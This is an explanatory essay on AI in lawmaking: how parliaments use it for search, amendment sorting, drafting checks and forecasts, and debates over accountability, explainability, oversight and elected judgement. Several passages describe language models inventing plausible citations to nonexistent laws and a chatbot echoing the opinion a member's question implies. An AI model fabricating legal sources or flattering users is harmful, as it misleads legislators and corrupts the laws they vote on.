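# Accountability, explainability and human autonomy when AI supports legislators and legal staff

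## Legislative and legal work with AI, and the terms of the debate

Parliaments, and the lawyers and officials who work for them, use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, summarise, draft and check legal texts. *Implementing AI in parliaments*, from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of 183 national parliaments, gives a preliminary figure for 2026 of 88% of parliaments reporting some use of AI. Many scholars and parliamentary bodies accept this use if people can see where AI played a part and learn why it produced what it did, and if an identifiable person, free to reject the output, answers for the result. Critics reply that current systems cannot fully meet these conditions, or that a parliament can meet all of them and still make law badly. Much of the disagreement depends on who does what to a bill before anyone votes on it.

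### How a bill becomes law, and who signs for it

Procedures differ between countries, but most bills go through similar stages. A bill limiting the deposit a landlord may demand to two months' rent, for example, might begin as an idea from a minister, a member, a party or a campaign group. Political staff, meaning the advisers and researchers who work for a member, a party group or a committee, gather material on what the present law allows, how large deposits usually are and what other countries have tried. Someone then sends instructions to a drafting lawyer, who turns them into clauses. This involves much more than wording, because an instruction to "cap deposits" leaves open whether a holding fee counts as a deposit, what happens to existing tenancies and which older Acts the bill has to amend. A careful drafter sends such questions back to the people with authority to settle them.

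A member or minister then introduces the bill. A committee examines it, often clause by clause, and may hear witnesses. Members propose amendments in committee and usually again in the full chamber. Clerks, the chamber's permanent and politically neutral officials, advise the chair on whether an amendment is in order, arrange the amendments for debate and keep the record. After the final vote, and the agreement of a second chamber where there is one, the head of state usually signs the bill and an official journal publishes it. The last step is consolidation. Many Acts consist largely of edits to older Acts (such as replacing "three" with "two" in section 4), and editors merge these edits into the older text so that readers can see the current law.

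People sign for less than they contribute. Members put their names to bills and amendments and cast votes. A minister may have to vouch for more. In the United Kingdom, section 19 of the Human Rights Act 1998 requires the minister in charge of a bill to state in writing either that it is compatible with the rights in the European Convention or that the government wishes to proceed anyway. Clerks certify the text. In the US House of Representatives, the Clerk attests that the official copy of a bill is the version the House passed. Drafting lawyers and political staff usually sign nothing that the public sees. They answer to a head of office or to the member who employs them, even when their sentences become law unchanged. Law clerks, who research and draft for judges, are in much the same position.

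### The tasks AI performs along the way

At the earliest stage, AI mostly searches and summarises. *Report on AI in Parliamentary Context* (Palmirani, Bresciani and colleagues, 2024) describes Archibot, a tool that answers questions from the European Parliament's historical archives. It handles thousands of requests a month, compared with the hundreds that the archive's staff had handled alone. The Austrian parliament has had a media monitoring system for its members since 2017 and later added automatic abstracts to it. Finland's Committee for the Future went further in 2021, when its members questioned GPT-3 at a hearing. The organisers had set up this early language model with two "personalities", one for technology and business and one for environmental policy.

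Amendments are another natural use for AI, because a contested bill can attract far more of them than anyone has time to read. Both French chambers use AI to sort and classify amendments, according to COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report* (2026), a survey by the conference of EU-affairs committees from the Union's parliaments. The Italian Senate has one program that recognises references to other laws and another that helps staff manage and edit amendments. French government officials adapted a language model to create LLaMandement, which summarises amendments for the memoranda that ministers take into the chamber.

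Bar-Siman-Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the aim of AI in drafting as supporting human drafters, and warns that replacing them would raise serious constitutional, legal and ethical concerns. Much of that support consists of checking. The IPU's *The role of AI in parliaments* suggests using software to compare a draft with existing legislation and find overlaps and contradictions. PSA Parliaments, a group of scholars within the UK's Political Studies Association, reports that Italy's parliament has piloted checks of amendments against constitutional and legal limits. The US House has used its Comparative Print Suite since October 2022 to show how a bill would change current law, with insertions and deletions marked in colour. The software displays an alert when it cannot carry out an amendment, which may be due to a drafting error,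 a fault in the stored text of the law, or an amendment that current law already contains. Palmirani and colleagues put the suite's accuracy at 90%, so lawyers still need to check its output.

Impact analysis estimates what a bill would do once in force. The US Congressional Budget Office, for example, has a model of how economic growth and the federal budget affect each other, and uses models like this one to estimate how major proposals would change the deficit.

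These tasks differ in how much depends on them. Administrative help covers work such as transcribing a debate or scheduling a meeting, where a mistake is a nuisance that someone will probably notice. Substantive help affects what members believe about a text, or the words they vote on. A decision settles which clause goes into the bill, whether an amendment is in order, or how a member votes. Palmirani and colleagues surveyed 14 countries and the EU institutions and found AI used only to assist decision-makers, not to replace them.

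The line between administrative and substantive help is much harder to maintain. The same paper lists summarising and ordering amendments among the administrative tasks. But if an amendment to the deposit bill exempts furnished flats and the summary omits the exemption, a member who reads only the summary will vote without knowing about it. The paper identifies predictive modelling of a bill's effects as the use most likely to sway parliamentary decisions, although this too is only assistance. The IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* advises extreme caution about bringing AI into core legislative systems, and recommends that parliaments first try uses such as summaries in a separate "lab" environment.

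### How the systems produce their output

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit the training text, and then train it further to follow instructions. Neither training the model nor generating text with it requires a register of the laws in force.

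This is why a language model can cite a law that does not exist. Legal citations follow a regular pattern of title, year and section number, which appears many thousands of times in the training text. For a famous statute, the correct title and year are by far the most probable continuation, so the model cites it correctly. For an obscure statute, the probabilities spread over many candidates, and the model may combine a plausible title, year and number that no parliament ever enacted together. The false citation reads as fluently as a true one because the same calculation produces both. Newer models make this mistake less often, and many products let the model search before it answers, but a probable citation may still not match a valid law.

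Software can also mishandle real laws. Palmirani and colleagues point out that "art. 3" and "art. 13" are nearly identical strings, whatever the articles contain, so software that groups texts by similarity may put them together. A repealed Act that lawyers cited for decades can outweigh its successor in a statistical model because it occurs more often in the data. A provision often depends on definitions or exceptions in another text that it refers to, so a system that processes the provision alone will miss part of its meaning.

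In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers questions using documents found by a search. Staff first index a collection, such as all statutes in force. When a user asks a question, the software searches the index and adds the most relevant passages to the request, and the model writes an answer from them, preferably with links. Archibot works this way, with an index of more than 100,000 documents. The method lets readers compare the answer with its source, which a language model alone does not. However, the search may return the wrong passage or an outdated version of the right one, and the model may misstate even a correct passage.

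A rule-based system applies rules that people have written in advance. For the deposit bill, if the deposit D is greater than twice the monthly rent R, the landlord must return D − 2R. With a rent of 900 and a deposit of 2,400, the landlord must return 600. The same input always gives the same answer, and the system can list every rule it applied. The weak point is the writing of the rules, which requires legal interpretation even when it looks like programming. For example, somebody has to decide whether a houseboat is a dwelling before the program can calculate anything. Bar-Siman-Tov, summarising other scholars, notes that statistical methods are good at finding patterns but often lack transparency, while rule-based ones can struggle with complex, real-world data. Hybrid AI combines the two, often using Akoma Ntoso, an XML standard for marking up legal documents.

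### What the main terms mean

Transparency means giving people appropriate, understandable information about an AI system and when it was used. *Is AI becoming democracy's little helper?*, from Unbias the News, describes a Brazilian councilman who had ChatGPT write an entire bill in June 2023. Colleagues voting on such a bill can consider its origin only if someone tells them. The IPU's *Ethical principles: Transparency* recommends labelling every AI-assisted document with the tool and version used.

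The IPU treats explainability as one part of transparency, but a parliament could label every document it produces and still be unable to explain a given output. Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn, in terms they can use, why a system produced that output. If a clerk asks why the software grouped amendment 212 with amendment 40, a usable answer would be that both change the figure in clause 3. The explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it reports what in fact led to the output, whereas many explanations only sound plausible. The IPU's own definition is more demanding in one respect, because it refers to the ability of humans to "understand and trust" each output. Including trust is odd, because a good explanation will sometimes show the clerk that the grouping was a mistake, and trust ought then to fall.

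Justification consists of the legal or political reasons that support a text, whatever process produced it. The case for limiting deposits to two months' rent might be that higher deposits shut poorer tenants out of the market, while damage to a flat rarely costs more than that. Those reasons are equally good or bad whether a lawyer or a language model wrote the clause, and a complete technical account of the model would add nothing to them.

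The most useful definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens complains that the word has become a "dustbin filled with good intentions", and confines it to a specific relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify their conduct. The forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as public embarrassment, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for instance, often cannot punish but can still get a wrong put right. Bovens requires that consequences be possible because this distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information.

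Suppose the deposit bill refers to an Act that parliament repealed years ago. A committee calls in the minister, asks how the error got there, criticises the answer and forces the minister to withdraw the clause. This process contains every element of Bovens's definition of accountability. Publishing a log of the ministry's AI use on a website would have provided transparency, but Bovens explicitly says this is not enough, because transparency does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a particular forum. Consultation also falls outside the definition, because it gathers views before a decision, while accountability concerns past conduct.

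The IPU uses the word "accountability" differently. Its *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024) base it on auditability, meaning the ability to trace a system through its whole life cycle, and on risk management. Both could provide a forum with evidence, but neither establishes who has to appear before whom or what happens if the answer is poor.

Decision-maker autonomy is the ability of the responsible person to form their own view and to reject or change a system's proposals. A member who receives AI voting advice on 300 amendments an hour before the vote is formally free to ignore it, but has little chance to form their own view. Constitutional lawyers discuss a related idea, the free mandate, under which members vote by their own judgement and are not bound by instructions. Palmirani and colleagues apply it mainly to unequal access, because a party group that can afford better software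 may gain influence that voters did not give it, and a member with weak digital skills may find it harder to take part at all. The IPU's principle of "human autonomy" is broader, covering citizens as well as members, and focuses on freedom from manipulation.

### Three models of supervision

Human oversight means that people can review, correct or stop an AI system. The IPU distinguishes three forms. With a human in the loop, a person mediates every decision the system makes, as when a clerk approves each grouping of amendments before it takes effect. The IPU concedes that this is not always feasible when the volume is high. With a human on the loop, people intervene during the system's development, then monitor it and step in when necessary. Clerks might set the categories for sorting amendments and then monitor the results. Human in command, the widest model, extends to the system's economic,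 social, legal and ethical effects and may include public feedback. A parliament might ask, for instance, whether its sorting tool disadvantages small parties.

The European Commission's expert group had already named the same three approaches in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The phrases are also common in the debate about weapons, where "human in the loop" means much the same as in the IPU's text but "human on the loop" does not. In its 2012 work on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch defined a human on the loop as an operator who could override the robot's actions. *Principles into Practice*, a publication on military ethics, similarly describes a supervisor who monitors the system and can intervene. Both definitions centre on the power to override a running system, whereas the IPU gives more weight to work done before the system goes live. A parliament could therefore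 arguably claim to have a human on the loop if its staff helped to configure a tool and now review its output from time to time. Human Rights Watch would probably object, since it counts weapons under very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop.

The IPU defines "in command" by breadth of view, but the phrase can also mislead readers by suggesting someone who can switch the system off. The same guidance separately recommends that each parliament name a post or body with the power to withdraw a system.

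In *The End of the Loop*, an article on the US Department of Defense, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the image of the loop suited simple, linear systems and has outlived its usefulness as systems have grown more complex. DiNapoli observes that finding a place for a person in or on the loop provides some comfort that humans are ultimately accountable. The argument is worth taking seriously in legislative work, where a researcher may use one tool to find the relevant law, a drafter another to check the clauses, and a party group a third to summarise the result for its members. Each supervises one tool, and the member who votes may see only the last summary.

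## Why transparency, explainability and autonomy are said to come first

A member who votes after reading only an AI summary depends on a tool that someone else supervised. Many writers regard transparency, explainability and the autonomy of the person who decides as threshold conditions, which such a tool must meet before its advantages count at all. Parliament could instead treat the tool's transparency and explainability as good qualities to weigh against its speed, cost and accuracy. Suppose a program summarises amendments to the deposit bill with fewer errors than tired staff make at midnight, but nobody can find out why it keeps some details and drops others. Its accuracy may make up for this if explainability is only desirable, but if explainability is a threshold, parliament should not use the program.

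De Vrieze, of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, argues in *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process* that members and staff must be able to question how a tool reached a conclusion before its output has a legitimate place in legislative scrutiny. The argument relies on Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's principle that democratic institutions cannot depend on systems they do not understand. But parliaments already depend on many things that few members understand, including economic forecasts and the software that counts their votes, so the claim needs an argument for why lawmaking is special.

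### From the nature of law to the need for explanation

The fullest argument of this kind comes from Palmirani (2022), in *A Smart Legal Order for the Digital Era*. Monica Palmirani, a professor of legal informatics at the University of Bologna, supports using computers in lawmaking. During the pandemic, governments issued and repeatedly amended hundreds of regulations, and health systems and contact-tracing apps had to keep up. Her "Smart Legal Order" framework would let institutions issue norms in a form that machines can process, with the same legal value as the ordinary text. She objects to one way of doing this, Rules as Code, which the New Zealand government took up in 2018. Officials first model a rule as a flow chart or program and then derive the legal wording from it. Palmirani finds the idea fascinating but thinks it rests on a technocratic assumption that formulas can capture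 everything.

She begins by claiming that law contains not only formal rules but also principles and values, which are hard to reduce to fixed formulas. For example, a court reviewing the deposit cap might ask whether the cap restricts landlords' property rights more than its purpose requires. The answer to this proportionality test depends on the circumstances and on how much weight each interest deserves, and it may change over time.

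Legal terms are also left open on purpose. Legal theorists use H. L. A. Hart's phrase "open texture" for the way general words leave unclear cases at their edges, which lets judges apply old words to new situations. Palmirani adds that ambiguity in a law is often a tool of negotiation rather than a drafting error, and that some norms conflict by design, to balance one institution or level of government against another. If the deposit bill lets landlords deduct "reasonable" cleaning costs, that may be because two parties could not agree on anything more exact. A drafting tool that flags the word as vague and proposes a fixed sum would reopen the deal, perhaps without the drafter noticing.

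Prediction raises a different problem because it relies on past data, so it works only while events follow the same trend. The pandemic, for example, produced behaviour that past data could not have predicted. Predictions can also change what they predict. If a model forecasts that the deposit cap will push up rents, landlords who hear the forecast may raise theirs in advance. Human forecasters face the same difficulties, so this is no reason to prefer them. But members need to know which years and places the data cover to judge whether a forecast fits the present case.

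Palmirani writes that without transparency and engagement, it is difficult for the person who receives the output to form an independent opinion. She notes that AI specialists often appeal to trustworthiness, which implies that people need not know every detail of a network with millions of parameters. She replies that an independent opinion also depends on whether someone can explain the logic of the algorithm and audit the dataset.

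This step makes explainability a threshold requirement, and Palmirani gives it less support than the other steps. Her points about principles and open terms show that people have to interpret the law, but not that the interpreter needs to know how a tool works. Similarly, a judge does not need to know how a barrister came to think of an argument. Her point about prediction supports the step better, but only for tools that predict.

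### Rules that carry themselves out

Palmirani's most distinctive claim is that a rule computers enforce automatically could lose its normativity, the characteristic that makes it a norm, because it executes itself without any voluntary participation by the individual. Under ordinary law, a landlord learns of the deposit cap and decides whether to comply, and a landlord who refuses can argue in court that the payment was not a deposit. If banks built the cap into their payment systems, any deposit above the limit would fail to go through, and the landlord would have no choice to make. Palmirani draws on the work of Rainer Forst and Klaus Günther, two German theorists. On this view, a norm guides people who can understand it and could break it, whereas automatic enforcement gets the same result without guiding anyone.

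Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar whom Palmirani relies on, reaches a similar conclusion by considering the limits of programming. As Palmirani and colleagues summarise her work, code-driven law combines lawmaking, interpretation and enforcement in a single automated action, so it assumes that programmers can foresee every case. Law written as text also gives people stable expectations, but without "freezing" the future. Laurence Diver calls the attitude behind such automation "computational legalism", and stresses the value of the delay between reading a rule and feeling its effect, when people can interpret or contest it.

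Palmirani defends a creative role for disobedience. She limits it to "conditions of justice and generality" but does not elaborate much. Her examples are copyright infringement, which led to the Creative Commons licences, and changes in the law on the end of life and same-sex marriage. In each case, critical thinking about an existing rule helped to replace it or to create a new right. A system that made breaches impossible would remove one way for a society to find out that a law is wrong. Palmirani (2025) makes the point again in a lecture, *AI4LEGS Legal-Informatics Approaches to LMS & Law in Legislation*, where she lists a "right of disobey" among the sources of new norms.

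It is less clear how much room the Smart Legal Order would leave for dissent. It would record several valid interpretations of a provision side by side, allow new circumstances to defeat legal conclusions, and let rules that no longer work be deactivated. These protections are valuable but mostly serve institutions and legal experts, and none of them would let a landlord break the deposit cap and accept the consequences.

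Automatic enforcement seems to threaten normativity only when people have no opportunity to understand and contest a rule. Employers in many countries deduct income tax before paying employees, yet tax law is still law. Employees can read the rules, reclaim what they overpaid and vote for a party that would change the rate. This limit is consistent with Palmirani's position, since she demands transparency and does not object to automation in general.

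This critique has even less to do with the demand for explainability. The bank's program applies a single written rule, so it is about as explainable as software can be, yet Hildebrandt's and Diver's objections still apply to it. The inner workings of a language model that drafts the deposit clause are obscure, but courts can interpret the clause, landlords can break it and parliament can amend it, just as if a lawyer had written it. The critique of treating law as code concerns the form that law takes, so it doesn't settle whether legislators need explanations from their research and drafting tools.

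The person whose autonomy is at stake also changes. In the abstract, Palmirani asks how to preserve the autonomy of the decision-maker, but self-executing norms mainly threaten the autonomy of the people subject to them. A member who uses AI to summarise amendments is in a different position from a landlord whose payment fails. The cases are similar in that a parliament that passes a text nobody has understood also turns a decision into something that merely happens. But this similarity has to be argued for separately, which Palmirani's colleagues have since tried to do.

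### How the Bologna group developed the view

Salvatore Sapienza, a legal scholar in the group, argued in 2025 that fairness, explainability, autonomy and accountability depend on each other. An example makes this plausible. If a sorting tool tends to place amendments from small parties at the bottom of the list, members can hardly show that this is unfair unless they can find out why it happens. A chair who does not know of the pattern has no real opportunity to reject the order, and can say little to defend it when a committee asks. Autonomy also depends on fairness, because unequal access to explanations leaves some members less able to judge for themselves.

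Some of these links are stronger than others. A minister can be accountable for a bill without understanding how every clause came about, because political responsibility traditionally covers the mistakes of officials whose work the minister never saw. Explanations improve the minister's answer, but the minister has a duty to answer even without them. It is hard to believe that each principle requires all the others, because one opaque tool would then destroy them all, including accountability.

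Sapienza also contrasts debate with a model that seeks agreement with its user, which moves the concern from how the software works to what happens between people. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the political scientist James Fishkin for the view that constitutional legitimacy requires free debate among diverse viewpoints. A member who asks a chatbot whether the deposit cap is a good idea may get a polished version of the opinion the question implied. The member can ask for counterarguments, and *L'intelligenza artificiale e parlamenti* (Palmirani, 2026), a report by the Bologna group, suggests that people may one day use AI to test their own beliefs. In a chamber, though, objections come whether or not the member asks for them. The same report warns that language models do not detect silence, which can be a form of political dissent. A summary of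 what people said about a bill will therefore miss those who refused to take part.

Within the group, Bresciani and Palmirani (2024) pose the strongest challenge to the threshold claim in *Constitutional Opportunities and Risks of AI in the law-making process*. They point out that human experts are opaque too. Members of parliament may not have full access to the reasons behind an expert's opinion, and the public may be unable to follow those reasons. Yet no constitutional democracy bans experts from parliament, and some courts insist on them. The Italian Constitutional Court, for example, requires legislators who decide on compulsory vaccination to take account of the state of scientific knowledge. Anyone who objects to AI because advice must be transparent should therefore also object to unelected experts, or concede that the principle is not decisive.

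Bresciani and Palmirani see a limit to the comparison with experts when AI is "enhancing", meaning that it performs tasks beyond human ability, such as finding patterns in massive amounts of data. Other specialists can examine an expert's opinion in public, so a debate remains possible even if most members cannot join in. When no human can retrace the AI's analysis, members can only accept or reject it, which Bresciani and Palmirani compare to accepting religious truths. Their main worry about such tools is therefore the loss of parliamentary debate, and they recommend research on explanation to make debate possible again.

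The comparison with experts is persuasive about opacity, but a human expert also has a name and a reputation, and a committee can call the expert back when the advice turns out badly. An AI system offers none of this unless a person answers for it. In the 2026 report, Bresciani considers AI compatible with representative democracy on condition that its results are never binding, that they remain open to public discussion, and that someone bears political responsibility for the decision to rely on them. Bresciani sets the same conditions for human expertise, and adds that parliaments should control the tools from the development stage, that users should be able to understand and contest the results, and that parliament should be able to reverse any solution the software suggests.

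The group has not settled how much freedom autonomy requires. Bresciani and Palmirani wrote in 2024 that even a member's choice to rely on AI unconditionally can in principle be a political choice, as long as the member remains legally free to do otherwise. In 2026 Bresciani warned that unequal access to AI can reduce a member's actual autonomy even when the member remains formally free to decide. The later position is more convincing, because the legal right to disagree is of little use to someone who lacks the information to do so. Gangi Chiodo (2026), in *The hand on the pen*, an article on the Italian parliament, likewise concludes that nominal human oversight is necessary but not sufficient, and wants enforceable standards to keep algorithmic assistance separate from algorithmic authorship.

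### Whether people will accept AI, and whether they should

Arguments for putting transparency, explainability and human autonomy first often mix a prediction with a moral claim. The prediction is that members, staff and citizens will not accept AI in lawmaking unless it meets these conditions, which surveys or experiments could prove wrong. The moral claim is that people should not accept AI without them, which no survey can settle. Actual acceptance can differ from justified acceptance, meaning acceptance that people have good reason to give. For example, staff may use an opaque tool because it saves them time, and citizens may reject a well-explained one because they dislike the idea of using AI in lawmaking.

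*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) covers both actual and justified acceptance. It suggests that explanations in the form of legal argument could improve trust in AI and acceptance of it among lawyers, which is a claim about actual acceptance. It also gives another benefit of such explanations, which is that people can understand and contest them. That is a reason for justified acceptance, and it would hold even if nobody's trust increased. *Hybrid AI to enhance legal drafting with LEOS* (Palmirani, Corazza and colleagues, 2025), a study in cooperation with the European Commission, lists building trust in AI among its aims. Success would show that drafters had come to trust the tool, but a pleasant interface can also build trust, and whether drafters were right to trust the tool would depend on how well it worked.

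Most of the arguments from legal theory support only the moral claim. If self-executing rules stop being norms, people have reason to reject them however popular they are. The defence of disobedience and the concern for open debate are also moral arguments. Palmirani's point about prediction gives people grounds to doubt a forecast, but she offers no evidence that they do. The comparison with human experts is also about when acceptance is justified, and it supports a lower standard for ordinary assistance. De Vrieze's statement about legitimacy is a moral claim, but the same article warns that careless adoption could undermine trust, which is a prediction.

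The prediction still has some moral weight. A parliament whose voters distrust its methods has a problem even if their distrust is mistaken, and it may reasonably adopt safeguards to reassure them. But this reason for safeguards would disappear if people got used to opaque tools. Keeping the conditions in that case would require an argument that does not depend on public opinion.

### Explanation as one route to independent judgement

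Palmirani (2022) treats explanation and audit as conditions for independent opinion. In *Evolution in the Usage of AI in Parliaments*, Palmirani (2024) makes the stronger claim that a visual approach to communicating results "guarantees the autonomy of decision-makers". This is too strong, because a member may have no time to study the display or may find a wrong explanation convincing.

It is less clear that autonomy requires explanation. In the earlier example, the AI summary leaves out the exemption for furnished flats. The member can discover the omission by reading the amendment, or a colleague who opposes the exemption may point it out. The clerks could also have tested the program on 200 old amendments and warned members that it often misses exemptions. Each of these helps the member reach an independent view without revealing why the program left the exemption out. People often judge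 human advisers the same way, by checking their work and comparing it with that of others.

Legal reasons can also give people what they expect from explanations of software. *LLMs in Parliaments*, by Mobilio and colleagues, considers a language model that assesses whether a bill respects the division of powers between the Italian state and its regions. If the model cites the relevant constitutional provision and gives an argument, a lawyer can judge the argument on its merits. The lawyer can then see whether the bill intrudes on regional powers, even if the argument does not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer.

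These alternatives stop working when there is nothing to compare the output with, and explainability then comes close to being necessary. If a model estimates that the deposit cap will remove 4% of flats from the rental market, no member can check the figure against a text, and the true effect will be known only years later, if ever. A rival model may rest on the same data. Members who want to form their own view need to know the estimate's assumptions about landlords and the source of its data. Palmirani and colleagues ask that predictive models be explainable enough for all members to debate their results.

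A member who checks one summary may find it accurate and still miss a pattern across hundreds, such as a tendency to shorten the amendments of small parties. Only an audit of the whole system is likely to reveal this. Parliament as an institution may therefore need access to the data and test results, even where individual members can manage without explanations.

The conditions should therefore vary with the task. A spelling checker needs little more than visible corrections that the drafter can refuse. A summary of amendments should link to the full text, and staff should test the program regularly. A forecast should come with an account of its assumptions and data. If software were to rule amendments out of order, members would need reasons that they could challenge before a human authority. Bresciani and Palmirani think that handing such decisions to AI would probably breach constitutional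 principles anyway.

Their category of enhancing AI is too broad to settle which tasks need the strictest conditions. A program that summarised 5,000 amendments overnight would exceed human ability in one sense, but a clerk could still check any single summary. A pattern that no specialist can retrace is a much more serious obstacle to debate. How easily people can check the output is a better guide to how strict the conditions should be than whether they could have produced it themselves.

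The ability to reject what a system proposes varies far less, since even the drafter with the spelling checker should have it. The Bologna group's 2026 report reflects this difference in its list of principles. It calls the decision-maker's autonomy a pillar and states that the group's tools should never replace the legal expert or the decision-maker, but on transparency it promises only elements of intelligibility and explanation "ove possibile" (where possible). Sapienza's chapter treats explanation as a means to autonomy when it discusses a tool that finds similar bills. He rates the tool's risk as low under EU law, but still describes an interface that explains its output to protect the user's autonomy.

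## Why political judgement is said to belong only to elected people

Suppose a language model recommends capping deposits at two months' rent and accurately explains why. It estimated how many tenants the cap would help and how much landlords would lose, and it gave the tenants more weight. Members can follow every step and are free to reject the figure, so the model meets the demands for transparency, explainability and autonomy. Some lawyers and politicians would still object if parliament let the model settle the matter. The function AI performs is decisive for them, and they think only people with democratic authority should weigh tenants' interests against landlords'.

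### Knowledge and judgement

Mauro Zamboni, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, has built a framework on this idea. It separates two kinds of legislative work, according to the abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). Epistemic functions are acquiring, organising, analysing, comparing and communicating knowledge. Legislative judgement is setting the future direction of the law, balancing competing public interests, justifying the choice in public and taking responsibility for it. Zamboni argues that AI can greatly strengthen the epistemic functions, but that judgement should stay with the institutions that hold legislative authority.

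For the deposit bill, the usual size of deposits and the average cost of damage to a flat are matters of knowledge. Deciding whether the law should protect poorer tenants at some cost to landlords takes judgement. Many questions require both. To decide whether small landlords need an exemption, a committee has to find out how many would sell up without one and judge how much that matters.

Zamboni applies the distinction to the adoption, implementation and evaluation of laws, and AI's proper role depends on the function at each stage. Two years after the cap takes effect, for example, a program could count the disputes over deposits. But someone would have to define success, which might mean stable rents or fewer tenants turned away, before the program could be used to show that the cap had failed.

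"Elected people" is shorthand here for the "democratically authorised institutions" to which Zamboni assigns political judgement. Unelected members of the UK's House of Lords, for example, amend bills. Their authority comes from the constitution, and a program has no such authority, however good its advice.

This view can be stricter or more lenient than the demand for explainability. It rules out letting even a fully explainable model set the deposit cap. Taken alone, it would permit an opaque forecast of rents, because forecasting supplies knowledge rather than political judgement. A parliament could consistently hold both views, using Zamboni's to decide what AI must never do and the demand for explanation to set conditions for AI's other uses.

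People who judge a political system mainly by its results may see no reason to reserve judgement for anyone, or to reject a model's laws if they worked better. Bresciani and Palmirani discuss the fear that this view leads to "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. One difficulty with this view is that members who disagree about the deposit cap disagree partly about which results are better, and a record of accurate predictions cannot settle that. Constitutional democracies also tend to value the procedure by which they reach decisions, not only the outcome.

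### New laws from old data

Zamboni supports the distinction by contrasting the "future-constitutive" character of legislation with the "past-dependent" capacity of AI. Palmirani similarly argues that forecasts fail when events depart from the old trend. Zamboni goes further, because a new law is itself meant to change the trend. For example, if a parliament caps rental deposits, it creates a rental market that no existing data describe.

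In *Can AI agents make law?*, Benjamin Ricaud and Artem Galushko asked six families of language models to write a constitution for a community of AI agents, a subject with no direct precedent in human law. In each of 40 sessions, one model played several characters, such as an idealist and a libertarian, who debated and voted. Ricaud and Galushko measured how close each of the 627 resulting clauses was to human constitutions and digital-rights law, and found that most combined familiar legal ideas with technical vocabulary. Several clauses let agents modify themselves, for instance, but the models treated this as a kind of learning and did not address what else it would change.

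These results support Zamboni less than they seem to. Ricaud and Galushko cite the theory that human law develops mainly through "transplants", with lawmakers borrowing rules from other countries or periods and adapting them. If so, most parliaments would also look unoriginal by the same measure. Some of the models' clauses also had no precedent in human constitutions, such as one that treated returning an agent to an earlier version of itself as a harm requiring consent. AI already contributes to research in mathematics and physics, so training on past work does not limit a system to repeating it.

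A better reason for caution is the finding that each family of models had its own leaning. Z-AI's models devoted 50% of their clauses to cognitive autonomy and expression, while GPT-OSS devoted 12%. These figures show what the models emphasised in a constitution for AI agents, which is very different from a housing bill. But if similar leanings appear in ordinary legislation, a parliament that left judgement to a model would make a political choice when it picked the supplier, probably without debating it.

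The case for reserving political judgement for elected people does not depend on AI being unoriginal, because even a very inventive model would have no mandate to decide, for example, what landlords should give up.

### What constitutions already limit

Most constitutional systems restrict a parliament's power to delegate its legislative functions. Bresciani and Palmirani give two reasons for this non-delegation principle. Laws owe their legitimacy to an open procedure that involves minorities, and keeping legislative power in parliament prevents too much power from gathering elsewhere, usually in the executive. Both reasons apply if AI writes an entire law without humans making the decisions, and some legislative power would then pass to the system's developers.

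Laws that update themselves are a harder case. Bresciani and Palmirani mention a limit on interest rates that follows the market average, and speed limits that change with the weather. The deposit bill could require software to reset the cap every year at a level that would cover nine out of ten damage claims. Parliament would have chosen the principle, and the software would calculate the number. If the bill required only a "fair" level, the software would in effect choose the principle as well. Even with precise criteria, courts may be unable to review the result if no human can validate the analysis, and people may struggle to plan around a rule that keeps changing.

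Outside suppliers could threaten parliamentary autonomy, a legislature's freedom to run its own affairs. A company that changes how its summarising tool works could influence proceedings without anyone in parliament agreeing to the change. Bresciani and Palmirani also worry about systems inherited from a previous parliament that the current one cannot modify. They see parliament's need to keep working when the software fails as a constitutional reason not to replace human assistants completely.

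The majority and the opposition also need fair access to the tools and the data behind them. Where computing capacity is scarce, Bresciani and Palmirani suggest dividing it in advance by criteria such as the size of each group, as many parliaments do with debating time. They also demand substantial access for the minority. This matters more than the formula, because size alone would favour the majority, which can often use government analysts too.

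The gap between parliament and government may be wider than the gap between party groups. The Living Library summarises three futures outlined by the IPU. In the "AI-Augmented Assembly", AI supports human judgement. In the "Data-Driven Legislature", evidence increasingly displaces political deliberation. In the "Shadow Legislature", parliament is at a disadvantage because the executive has most of the AI. Policy Circle's *Can artificial intelligence strengthen democracy?* places Italy closest to the augmented model but leaves open which way it is moving. Conzutti's *Artificial Intelligence and Parliamentary Democracy* (2026) examines how AI could strengthen parliament's position towards the executive, including by helping it gather knowledge. If parliaments kept AI out of gathering knowledge as well as out of political judgement, members would keep their right to judge but might have to rely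 on the government for the facts.

The free mandate, a member's right to vote by their own judgement, seems the most direct protection against rule by software, though it guarantees only the opportunity to judge. It would certainly stop a parliament from obliging members to vote as a program advised. But it would probably not stop a member from always voting as a chatbot suggests, which Bresciani and Palmirani accept in principle as a political choice.

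### The European Parliament in November 2026

On 4 November 2026, European Parliament president Roberta Metsola told members at an event on the institution's use of AI that drafting an amendment with AI cannot replace a real debate with colleagues, and that AI legal research cannot replace the judgement that hard decisions need (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*). Officials were then worried about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cited laws that do not exist.

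Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, reports that Metsola accepts AI's help in drafting amendments but insists that members remain personally responsible for every legislative decision. She worries about what a member may skip when a finished text is so easy to get. For example, a member who wants to exempt furnished flats from the deposit cap would normally look for allies. One ally might ask for a time limit, and another might explain why tenants' groups will resist. A chatbot can produce a better-written amendment without the member having had any of these discussions.

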